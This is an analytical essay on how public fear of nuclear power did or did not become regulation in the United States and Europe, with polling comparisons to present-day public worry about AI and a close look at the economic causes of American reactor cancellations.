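# How public fear of a catastrophic technology becomes regulation: nuclear power and AI

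## What happened to nuclear power, and why is AI compared with it?

Nuclear power is electricity generated from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. The first commercial plants opened in the 1950s, and within two or three decades large parts of the public in many democracies thought they were dangerous. Governments and companies responded very differently. Austria banned reactors. Germany built a fleet of them and closed the last in 2023. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, although no national law forbade it. France built so many that by 2011 they supplied about three quarters of its electricity. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) compare it with nuclear power because many people fear AI too, and some experts think it could cause a catastrophe.

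The amount of public worry does not by itself explain which countries built nuclear plants and which stopped. In a European survey reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Public opinion*, 65% of people in France and 51% in Germany called their country's nuclear plants a risk. That is only one question in one survey, and Brouard, Gougou and colleagues (2013) write in *A Campaign Effect* that hostility to nuclear power has traditionally been stronger in some countries, including Germany and Belgium. Franchino (2014), in *The divergent social attitudes toward nuclear energy across Europe*, used eleven surveys of more than 100,000 Europeans between 1978 and 2008 and found that countries differed in the pattern of opinion as well as its level. The closer people lived to a plant, the more left and right disagreed in Germany and the less they disagreed in France. Worry was widespread but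 uneven, yet Thurner, Brouard and colleagues conclude in *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparison centred on Western Europe, that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest was enough to bring about anti-nuclear policy.

### Reactors, and who owned and licensed them

In a power reactor, uranium atoms split inside a core of metal-clad fuel, and the heat turns water to steam that drives a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat as its radioactive by-products decay, and water has to carry that heat away. If a large cooling pipe breaks and the emergency cooling also fails, the fuel can melt, which is called a meltdown. The molten fuel may then get through the steel vessel around the core and, at worst, through the containment building, the thick outer shell meant to keep radioactive material from escaping.

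American regulators at first expected the containment building to hold no matter what happened inside it. In the 1960s utilities began ordering much larger reactors, which produce more decay heat, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. According to the official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, a task force concluded in October 1967 that a melted core could breach containment if emergency cooling failed. The task force thought this was unlikely. Still, from then on the public's safety depended on preventing a severe accident, and engineers had done very little testing of emergency cooling.

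Congress created the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1946 and gave the government a near-monopoly of the technology. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, opened the technology to private companies and gave the AEC the conflicting civilian jobs of promoting reactors and protecting the public from them. The NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, an earlier edition of the official history, traces the public's later loss of trust in the agency to that combination.

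A company needed one approval to build a plant and another to run it. The AEC issued a construction permit once it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, and left some technical questions for later. When the plant was finished, the company applied for a licence to load fuel and start up. The AEC could order design changes between the two approvals, so the company began building before it knew everything the AEC would require.

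Private money paid for most of this. According to *Nuclear Power in the USA*, a profile by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, regulated utilities built most American reactors and passed on the capital cost, however much delays raised it. They recovered it through the rate base, the investment on which a state regulator lets a monopoly utility earn a return from its customers. Private insurers would cover an accident only up to $60 million per reactor, and in 1957 a General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant already under construction unless the government provided insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million of public cover.

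### The main dates

- 1963 to 1968: General Electric sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting a loss, in order to start a market. Westinghouse followed with similar contracts. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when reactors made up 49% of the generating capacity they bought. The two manufacturers lost hundreds of millions of dollars on the fixed-price deals.
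- 1974 and 1975: Congress split up the AEC, and the NRC took over licensing in January 1975.
- 28 March 1979: a stuck valve and operators' mistakes melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped.
- 26 April 1986: a reactor with no containment building exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and spread radioactive material across parts of Europe.
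- 11 March 2011: an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. The German government dropped a plan to run its reactors for longer and shut eight of them.
- April 2023: Germany closed its last three reactors.

Interest in nuclear power has since revived. In May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that had banned new reactors and scheduled the closure of old ones. In June 2026, Italy's Chamber of Deputies passed an enabling law for nuclear power. *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026) reports both votes and lists the technology companies that now sign contracts with reactor owners. Microsoft has agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which should restart in late 2027. The United States still has 94 reactors, which supply 19% of its electricity (Energy Collective, *The future of nuclear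 energy in the US and worldwide*, 2026).

Interest in nuclear power is much more widespread than construction. Work began on 11 reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Nuclear output worldwide reached a record that year. But Green (2026), a critic of nuclear power, notes in *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* that its share of the world's electricity fell to 8.8%, half its 1996 peak. Bernardi, in *New data insights*, credits technology companies with reviving the American industry but expects delays to keep worldwide growth incremental.

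### From worry to a binding rule

Public fear changes what an industry does only after several steps. First, people worry. Then the worry becomes salient, meaning that it affects how they vote or act and not only how they answer polls. Next, a person or body with the authority and a motive to act takes up the issue and makes a binding rule, which is a legal requirement enforced by penalties or the refusal of permits. Finally, the rule changes what companies build or how they run it.

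Austria rejected nuclear power entirely. In 1978, as opposition to its plant at Zwentendorf grew, the country held a referendum in which 50.5% voted against nuclear power (European Commission, *Europeans and Nuclear Safety*, 2010). The plant never opened, and in 1999 parliament passed a constitutional law for a nuclear-free Austria.

In France, public worry about nuclear power did not make it a salient political issue. *Nuclear Politics in France*, a history of policy since 1945, describes a public consistently more against nuclear power than for it. But the governing parties all supported reactors, so they competed little over the issue.

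Public pressure can change an industry's behavior even when no regulator acts on it, as happened in the United States. In the late 1960s, critics attacked the AEC over the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. *Sports Illustrated* ran a scathing article in January 1969. The AEC answered that the law let it regulate only radiation, and federal courts agreed. It also had little motive to seek wider powers, because it feared that requiring cooling equipment would put reactors at a disadvantage against coal plants that did not have to install it. Congress eventually provided the authority to regulate the discharges and covered most coal plants too. But according to the NRC, the dispute faded mainly because utilities had found lawsuits, delays and lost goodwill harder to bear than the cost of cooling towers.

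In May 1969 Minnesota, believing it had the authority, told the owner of a nuclear plant under construction to keep radioactive releases to about 3% of what the Atomic Energy Commission allowed. A federal appeals court struck down the limit in 1971, ruling that federal law overrode the state's (known as pre-emption), and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1972.

A new rule can also change little in practice. In June 1971 the AEC, hoping to reassure the public, proposed design objectives that cut permissible radioactive releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100. In 1968 most plants had already been releasing less than 1% of the old limit for gases and less than 3% of the limit for liquids. At those levels, most plants would have met the new objectives with no reduction in gases and at most a threefold reduction in liquids. Industry still protested, and many critics doubted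 that the AEC would enforce the objectives.

When public fear has an effect, it may lead to a safety rule, an obstacle to building or a ban. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened the training and testing of reactor operators and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. It also granted full-power licences to more than 40 reactors during the 1980s, so the fleet grew even as safety rules became stricter. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Thomas Wellock of the NRC described how opponents turned from federal officials to state and local ones, whom they persuaded to create obstacles to new plants or call referenda. Companies scrapped many planned plants as a result, but this did not make existing plants safer. A ban takes the choice away from companies, though a later parliament may lift it, as Belgium's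 did after 22 years. A safety rule can also become an obstacle if it costs enough, even if regulators didn't intend it to.

Researchers and advocates disagree about what decided the outcomes, and five explanations recur. The first is public opinion. MZES's *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, a Mannheim research project on Europe, found that opinion was an important driver of policy but that politicians kept a good deal of freedom in the critical decisions. The second is economics. Wellock said that most rejected or closed plants failed for economic reasons, and Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* lists rising costs, slow construction and weak demand alongside the accidents as causes of more than 120 cancelled American orders. The third is industry structure, beginning with ownership, because a regulated utility could recover its money only through prices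 that officials approved. The fourth is party politics. *Policy beyond politics* (Brouard and Guinaudeau, 2014) argues from French evidence that the effect of public opinion depends on whether parties have an incentive to fight over the issue. The fifth is regulation. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER, 2026), which favours free markets, holds that activist regulators contributed to cost overruns and delays.

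### How writers on AI use nuclear history

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and treaties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, was a precedent for regulating technology. Hundreds of AI and policy experts signed a Statement on AI Risk that ranked controlling AI alongside preventing nuclear war. The historian Röhrlich cites both in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* and cautions that nuclear history offers lessons but no blueprints.

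*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of this writing. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on the nuclear domain to make recommendations about AI, and found 43. They fall into four areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, with examples from the 1930s and 1940s such as physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret and the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The second is international security, where writers adapt ideas such as deterrence. Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival states would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening the infrastructure on which AI depends. The third is international institutions and agreements, including debate over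 an IAEA for AI and the question of how states could verify each other's compliance. The fourth, domestic safety regulation, is the newest.

That domestic group comes closest to the subject of public fear but barely covers it. Its topics are risk management inside companies, the powers of an oversight agency, liability for large accidents and the reporting of incidents, all of which concern how a good regulator should work. The topics Hatz describes don't include why a legislature would create a regulator, or whether frightened voters could make it do so. The way the review selected works may explain part of this gap. The nuclear search terms Hatz gives as examples include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", which would miss many studies of protest movements, political parties or electricity prices. The review also left out works with no explicit recommendation for AI.

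Critics object to the comparison on several grounds. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of device, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, while states controlled the early nuclear programmes. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has demonstrated the danger as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Röhrlich, however, considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review also question the method, because there has been only one nuclear age, with no second case to compare it with.

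Two of these objections are weaker when AI is compared with nuclear power stations. Private utilities owned most American reactors. Many countries also made their own decisions about nuclear power, so there is more than one case to study, although the cases were never independent of one another. Chernobyl, for example, frightened all of Europe at once.

Hatz's own reply is that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. Nuclear history gives writers a vocabulary for describing strategic situations, including how AI's situation differs. It shows that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious proposals, which makes it easier to discuss such proposals again. It also provides warnings. Even finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive.

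The reply is persuasive up to a point, but a difference between AI and reactors is instructive only if we know which feature of the nuclear case produced the result, and that is hard to establish. If American utilities stopped ordering reactors because the plants cost too much, their decision is poor evidence of what public alarm can do to AI companies, though it is much better evidence if alarm drove up the cost.

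## How frightened was the public of reactors, and how frightened is it of AI?

Psychologists began measuring the fear of nuclear power in the 1970s, while American utilities were still building dozens of reactors. In Oregon, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues gave people a list of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, swimming and X-rays, and asked how risky each one was. They also asked whether people took on each risk voluntarily, whether they could control it, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether scientists understood it.

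### Dread and unfamiliarity

Many of the ratings were correlated. Hazards that scored high for catastrophe, for example, usually scored high for loss of control too. Slovic therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic explains that two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. "Dread" is high for hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many at once, and that put some people at risk while others benefit. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic calls "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science.

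Nuclear power rated at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities. X-rays did not, although they also expose people to radiation. People found them more familiar and more voluntary, and dreaded them less. This suggests that people were judging how others used radiation, and who was in charge of it, more than radiation itself. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) similarly concludes that people's acceptance of a risk depends partly on how much they trust those who manage the technology and how much they benefit from it directly.

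People's desire for strict regulation was more closely related to dread than to the other dimension. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it.

Experts and laypeople ranked the 30 hazards very differently. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest, as did a group of students. Professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The assessors put X-rays seventh, while the League members put them 22nd. The assessors' rankings largely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year.

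The League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, even though they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year. They worried that a single accident might kill a great many people.

This helps to explain why an AEC campaign failed in the early 1970s. Wellock told the National Academies workshop that the agency had promoted statistics showing reactors to be much safer than accepted activities such as air travel. The public did not respond well, and critics later found faults in the method behind the statistics. Even sound numbers might not have helped much, because many people already believed that reactor deaths were rare.

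The early samples from Slovic's team were small, with 40 League members and 15 experts, and were not random. They are good evidence that people think about more than death rates when they judge a risk, but they can't show what share of Americans dreaded reactors or whether dread changed anyone's vote.

### Images older than the reactor

Some of the dread was older than nuclear power. Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, told the same workshop that radium became a worldwide sensation soon after its discovery around 1900. Writers described it as a modern alchemy, and manufacturers put it into consumer products as an "elixir of life". Soon there was also the figure of the mad scientist, who is corrupted by atomic power and turns it on the world. Books and films imagined an atomic apocalypse before the United States dropped the bomb on Japan in 1945.

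In the 1950s the American government tried to counter the image of the bomb with cheerful publicity about atomic electricity and farming. It was also secretive, and public anger about fallout from weapons tests turned into distrust of the AEC. That distrust carried over to reactors in the 1960s, when protesters shifted their attention to them from weapons. Weart thinks that fear of pollution added something more visceral than fear of accidents, disgust at the idea that a tiny particle of waste could do harm far away and long afterwards.

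The hopeful image persisted. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, a study by an industry body, the US Council for Energy Awareness, followed polls from the 1940s to the 1990s. It found that people had associated nuclear energy with both promise and peril from the start and fitted new information into those two images. An industry body had reasons to stress the promise, but the polls of the 1970s support that part of the finding.

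Weart's history explains why a power station could remind people of a bomb. It is less useful for explaining why countries made different decisions, since people in countries that built reactors had also heard of Hiroshima.

### What Americans told pollsters

The longest-running American polls show much more support for reactors than Slovic's rankings suggest. In the 1970s the pollster Harris asked people whether, in general, they were for or against "the building of more nuclear power plants" in the country. According to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, supporters outnumbered opponents two to one in October 1978. That same month, 64% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe.

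People could support reactors and still expect a worse accident. In a poll of the Washington, D.C., area soon after Three Mile Island, 52% thought a "much worse" accident was at least somewhat likely. Nationally, supporters of building more plants still narrowly outnumbered opponents. Many people thought the country needed the electricity and engineers could make the plants safe enough. In a poll of the Rocky Mountain states, 70% said safety systems could be perfected enough to prevent a repeat of the accident.

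The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who had reviewed three decades of polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, traced how opinion changed in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001). He used a series of Cambridge Reports polls that asked about "building more nuclear power plants" as one way to deal with the energy crisis. Rosa describes a vast majority in favour before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and a large and stable majority against after Chernobyl. "Vast" is too strong for at least one early poll. In 1976 Cambridge found 48% in favour and 31% against, with the rest undecided, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

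Since 1994 Gallup has asked a different question, whether people favour the *use* of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports a majority against it only once, in 2016. The two series need not conflict, because a person may be content with existing reactors and still not want more.

| Question | Date | In favour | Against |
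|---|---|---|---|
| Build more nuclear plants (HuffPost) | 1976 | 48% | 31% |
| A nuclear plant in your community (Resources) | October 1978 | 35% | 56% |
| Use nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | 1994 | 57% | 37% |
| Build more nuclear plants (Rosa) | March 1999 | 26% | 60% |
| Use nuclear energy for electricity (Gallup) | March 2025 | 61% | 35% |

Support for building has since recovered as well. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found 59% in favour of more plants, up from 43% five years earlier. Opponents still cite safety most often, with 44% giving it as their main reason and 14% naming toxic waste.

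Mentioning safety in the question could also change a poll's result a great deal. Resources compared twelve questions from the months after Three Mile Island that linked new plants to a statement about safety. Opposition varied by 40 percentage points, depending on how much reassurance the question offered. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt until safety questions were answered. But only 21% to 26% objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards, and no more than 20% wanted every plant to close for good. Most people wanted safety rules rather than a ban, and supported holding up construction if they didn't get them.

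Rosa found a similar hesitation over time. Most people opposed new plants when asked about the present, but large majorities in the late 1980s and 1990s expected nuclear power to be important in "the years ahead". The industry's supporters took this expectation as approval, whereas Rosa thinks Americans wanted to keep the option open in case energy ran short.

American utilities ordered no reactors through almost all of this, whether most people told pollsters they were for nuclear power or against it.

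### A plant nearby

Polls about building a plant in people's own community have given much more consistent results. Harris first found a majority against a local plant in October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, when Americans still backed more plants in general. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) asked about building a nuclear plant "in your area" to help supply the country's electricity, and found 45% in favour and 53% against. Opposition had been higher in each of Gallup's five earlier polls, between 2001 and 2007. In 2026, opponents also felt more strongly than supporters, with 34% of adults strongly against a local plant and 18% strongly for it.

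One reason for the gap is that the two questions divide the risks and benefits differently. If the country builds more reactors, everyone shares the electricity, and the person answering probably won't live near a plant. If the plant is local, that person bears the risk, while the electricity still goes to everyone on the grid. Unequal sharing of risks and benefits was one of the characteristics that correlated with dread in Slovic's ratings.

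Hypocrisy explains only part of the local opposition to nuclear plants. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 71% of people who wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power would also accept a plant in their area, while 86% of those who wanted less emphasis would oppose one. These figures imply that roughly a third of the opposition to a local plant came from people who wanted the national emphasis to stay as it was or had no view, and who had little objection to nuclear power elsewhere.

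Familiarity may reduce this fear. Bisconti (2026), a pollster who specialises in nuclear power, found that 70% of Americans would accept a new small reactor beside the nearest existing nuclear plant. Specifying a small reactor and an existing site made the question easier to agree to. Even so, most people in the survey held middling views that could shift either way.

### What Americans say about AI

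Most Americans also say that AI frightens them, at least when pollsters ask. In September 2026, 73% of adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a more starkly worded Politico poll from the same month, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" and 17% of both Trump's and Harris's voters thought this almost certain.

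Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 38% were very concerned that extinction "could potentially" happen, and 35% were "somewhat concerned". The second answer is a mild one, so the figures don't show that three quarters of Americans are terrified. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

People also have a wider range of everyday worries about AI than about reactors. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 80% thought mass unemployment at least somewhat likely. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk. This variety could make it easier to win majority support for "regulating AI" than for any particular law, because job protections and safety tests for models address different worries.

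Most people want AI to develop more slowly. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

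Public opinion on AI looks a lot like opinion on reactors in 1979, when many people would accept a pause until safety questions were answered, but few wanted to give up the technology. Support for safety rules is even higher. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

It is unclear how firm that 86% is. The only drawback in the question was slower development, which most people wanted anyway. In another poll, cited by Hashim and colleagues, the drawback was less welcome, and 60% agreed that the United States should slow down to make AI safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". The two questions differ in other ways too, so the drawback may not explain the whole gap. But a few words about safety changed the nuclear poll results so much that 86% is not a reliable estimate of how many voters would still support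 a particular bill after its opponents had described it.

Fear of AI divides Americans politically more than it did a few years ago. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals but had barely changed for conservatives, at 44%. There is a similar gap on the pace of AI, though majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, say "too quickly". Nuclear power divides the parties in the same direction. In 2025, Gallup found that 74% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats favoured using it.

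### Worried, but voting on something else

People's opinions about AI differ from its salience, which is how much it matters to them compared with issues such as prices and health care. For AI, this gap is very large. When the pollster David Shor compared the issues that mattered most to American voters in September 2026, AI came 22nd, about level with crime. Hashim and colleagues think that President Trump's opposition to AI regulation will hurt him politically, but they concede that AI was not yet a decisive electoral issue. They expect it to matter more to voters as AI takes jobs or causes accidents, which is plausible but only a forecast.

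When an issue has low salience, few people will change their vote over it, so politicians are free to ignore a large majority, or to act if they have some other reason to. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI in the AP-NORC poll, where 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Many people also had no firm view on nuclear power. In polls after Three Mile Island that let people say they were undecided, about one in three did. A week after the accident, despite heavy news coverage, 21% of people in the Rocky Mountain states called themselves "basically uninformed". Only 15% to 20% of the public wanted every plant closed, about the same share as strongly supported nuclear power.

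National measures of salience can also miss intense local opposition. Gallup's *Energy* reports that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area. 48% oppose it strongly, compared with 34% who strongly oppose a local nuclear plant. This opposition may not all be fear of AI, since neighbours may dislike a data centre for its noise or its effect on their electricity bills.

### How alike are the two fears?

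None of these AI polls used Slovic's scales, so AI's position on them can only be inferred. It probably scores high on dread. Majorities see some risk of a catastrophe, and eight in ten AP-NORC respondents wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, which suggests that they do not take control for granted. AI has also inherited frightening images, as radium did. In September 2026, Vice-President JD Vance told AI companies that they should stop if they were building Frankenstein.

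People also distrusted the companies in both cases. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. After Three Mile Island, consistent majorities accused the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, of hiding the danger from the public.

The complaint about AI is different, though. The nuclear industry and its regulators had told people for years that reactors were safe, and lost credibility when that looked doubtful. The heads of AI companies have themselves warned that AI is dangerous. In a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Many Americans must therefore believe the executives' warnings without trusting them to deal with the danger. That is awkward for an industry that wants to regulate itself. It also means that opponents of AI do not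 have to expose a hidden risk, as critics of the AEC did.

AI and reactors differ most clearly in how familiar they are to the public. Hardly anyone ever used a reactor, and the electricity it produced was no different from electricity made with coal. Brennan (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, describes plants as something most people see from afar, if at all, behind fences topped with barbed wire. Ahmed Abdulla, who chaired the session at the National Academies, thought trust was harder to build in nuclear power than in aviation or medicine because people saw little of its benefits in everyday life. By contrast, about one in four Americans uses a chatbot every day, according to Pew. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

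Familiarity and personal benefit seem to have made X-rays acceptable, but worry about AI has so far not fallen as its use has spread. Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found Americans using AI more and thinking worse of it. One possible reason is that using a chatbot makes only the chatbot familiar. People most fear future systems, which they can't try out and can't choose whether to live with. By Slovic's measures, those systems may be as unfamiliar as a reactor.

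Everyday use could matter more when a government considers a ban. When a reactor closes, its customers lose nothing they would notice as long as other plants supply enough electricity, but closing a popular chatbot would annoy millions of people the same day. A law against training more powerful frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, would be easier to accept because it could leave today's chatbots running, and few people would miss a model they had never used.

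## Did fear or economics stop reactor building?

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, and only four in 1975. They had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, which people often blame for the end of reactor building.

The table below compares reactor orders and cancellations with electricity demand, interest rates and public opinion. The order figures come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003* of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency in the US Department of Energy. The demand forecasts and bond rates come from the EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). Regional utility councils made each forecast in the year shown, and the ranges run from the lowest regional forecast to the highest.

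| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Forecast yearly growth in peak demand | Polls and events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 7.3–10.8% | Court orders wider environmental reviews |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 7.7–9.9% | Utilities cancel reactors for the first time |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 6.3–10.0% | Arab oil embargo |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 5.5–8.7% | Utilities postpone about half of their nuclear projects |
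| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 4.6–8.3% | New utility bonds pay 10.3%, up from 4.7% in 1965 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 4.9–7.3% | 48% favour more plants, 31% oppose them |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 3.2–6.3% | |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 3.3–6.0% | Supporters of more plants outnumber opponents two to one |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 1.9–5.6% | Three Mile Island, 28 March |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 1.5–4.4% | New utility bonds pay 13.4% |

Reactor orders collapsed four years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, while more Americans supported new plants than opposed them. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 also came before the accident. According to Koomey and Hultman (2011), utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, including the 28 ordered in 1974.

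Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. They start from a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, but utilities had ordered only two reactors in the year before the accident. The fleet also grew from 69 operable reactors in 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered earlier. The accident may have prevented orders from recovering, but that is a different claim and much harder to test.

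Fear could also have worked earlier and less visibly, through a determined minority that went to court and pressed regulators for stricter rules. The dates fit this explanation better. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine a reactor's environmental effects and the alternatives to it. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a study that found the ruling affected 88 reactors, all of them between the first permit and the final licence. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

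But the two biggest years for reactor orders came right after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Utilities may not have known how much the new rules would cost them, or they may have known and expected demand to grow fast enough to make the plants profitable anyway.

### Demand and the price of money

From about 1960 until the early 1970s, Americans used about 7% more electricity each year. At that rate consumption doubles in ten years, which is roughly how long a reactor could take to license and build. Utilities therefore had to order plants to meet demand that did not yet exist.

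The oil embargo raised the price of fuel, then the price of electricity, and slowed the economy. Growth in electricity demand fell to about 3% a year. Utilities like to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year, in case of breakdowns. Koomey and Hultman found that this reserve reached 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and stayed at 30% or more through 1984, which left the country with far more power stations than it needed.

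Lower growth does not fully explain why orders fell so suddenly, because utilities were slow to believe that growth had fallen. In 1974 their regional councils still forecast growth of 5.5% to 8.7% a year, yet orders dropped from 28 that year to four in 1975. One reason is that, at the end of 1974, utilities already had 55 operable reactors and more than 150 others on order or under construction.

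The other reason was that new plants had become hard to finance. Investor-owned utilities, which produced about three quarters of the country's electricity, had once paid for most new plants out of their own earnings. They raised 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53% by 1980. Over the same period, investors became wary. In 1965, 89% of a sample of utilities had bonds in the top few grades of Moody's scale, but by 1980 only 37% did. By 1975 utility shares were selling for about 80% of the value of the assets behind them, down from 230% ten years earlier. Selling new shares below asset value takes value from existing shareholders, so managers had a strong reason to build as little as possible.

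Utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, according to an official report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The report gives "worsening financial conditions" as the reason, along with "some scaling down" of expected demand. Interest rates then rose further, and some American rates peaked at about 20% between 1979 and 1981.

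The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had no shareholders and no difficulty raising money, but it cancelled four reactors in 1982, citing lower forecasts of demand. At least by the 1980s, therefore, weak demand could end a project on its own, even when money was available.

The 1983 study also asked why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors between 1972 and 1982. For large losses it took the reasons from the written decisions of state regulators, and for the rest it contacted the utilities. Many cancellations had more than one reason:

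- lower forecasts of demand: 52 reactors
- difficulty raising money: 44
- changing or uncertain safety regulation: 38
- a cheaper alternative, usually coal: 18
- refusal of a certificate by a state: 6

Companies have an interest in giving respectable reasons for expensive failures, so it is unsurprising that their list omits bad management. But an independent review ranked the causes in much the same order. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by the investigative office of Congress, put slower growth in demand first, difficulty with financing second, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system third, and doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power fourth.

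Utilities blamed finance alone for cancelling five reactors, but never blamed regulation alone for a cancellation. This supports the economic explanation less strongly than it seems to, because a new safety rule rarely stops a plant directly. Instead, it makes the plant more expensive or delays it, and the utility then reports that it can't raise the money.

### What a delay costs

Much of the disagreement about costs concerns interest. A utility starts paying for a reactor years before it can sell any electricity from it, and its loans accrue interest all that time.

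Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of labour and materials, and the utility borrows this in equal instalments at the start of each year of construction. It repays nothing until the plant opens, so the unpaid interest is added to the debt and compounds. If P is the yearly instalment, r the interest rate and n the number of years of construction, the debt on opening day is P × (1 + r) × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] / r. The rates of 5% and 13% are close to what good utility bonds paid in 1965 and 1980.

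| Construction time | Debt at 5% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.16 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 10 years | $1.32 billion | $2.08 billion |
| 5 years, then 3 years waiting for a licence | $1.34 billion | $2.11 billion |

The last row shows the worst kind of delay, because the utility has already borrowed all the money and no work is done during the wait. The three-year wait adds about $180 million to the bill at 5% and about $650 million at 13%.

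This makes it impossible to divide the blame neatly. For a five-year project at 5% interest, the three-year wait alone would have added $180 million and the higher interest rate alone $300 million, but the two together add $950 million. About half of that increase exists only because both happened at once, so someone could attribute that half either to regulators, as the cost of delay, or to the economy, as the cost of credit.

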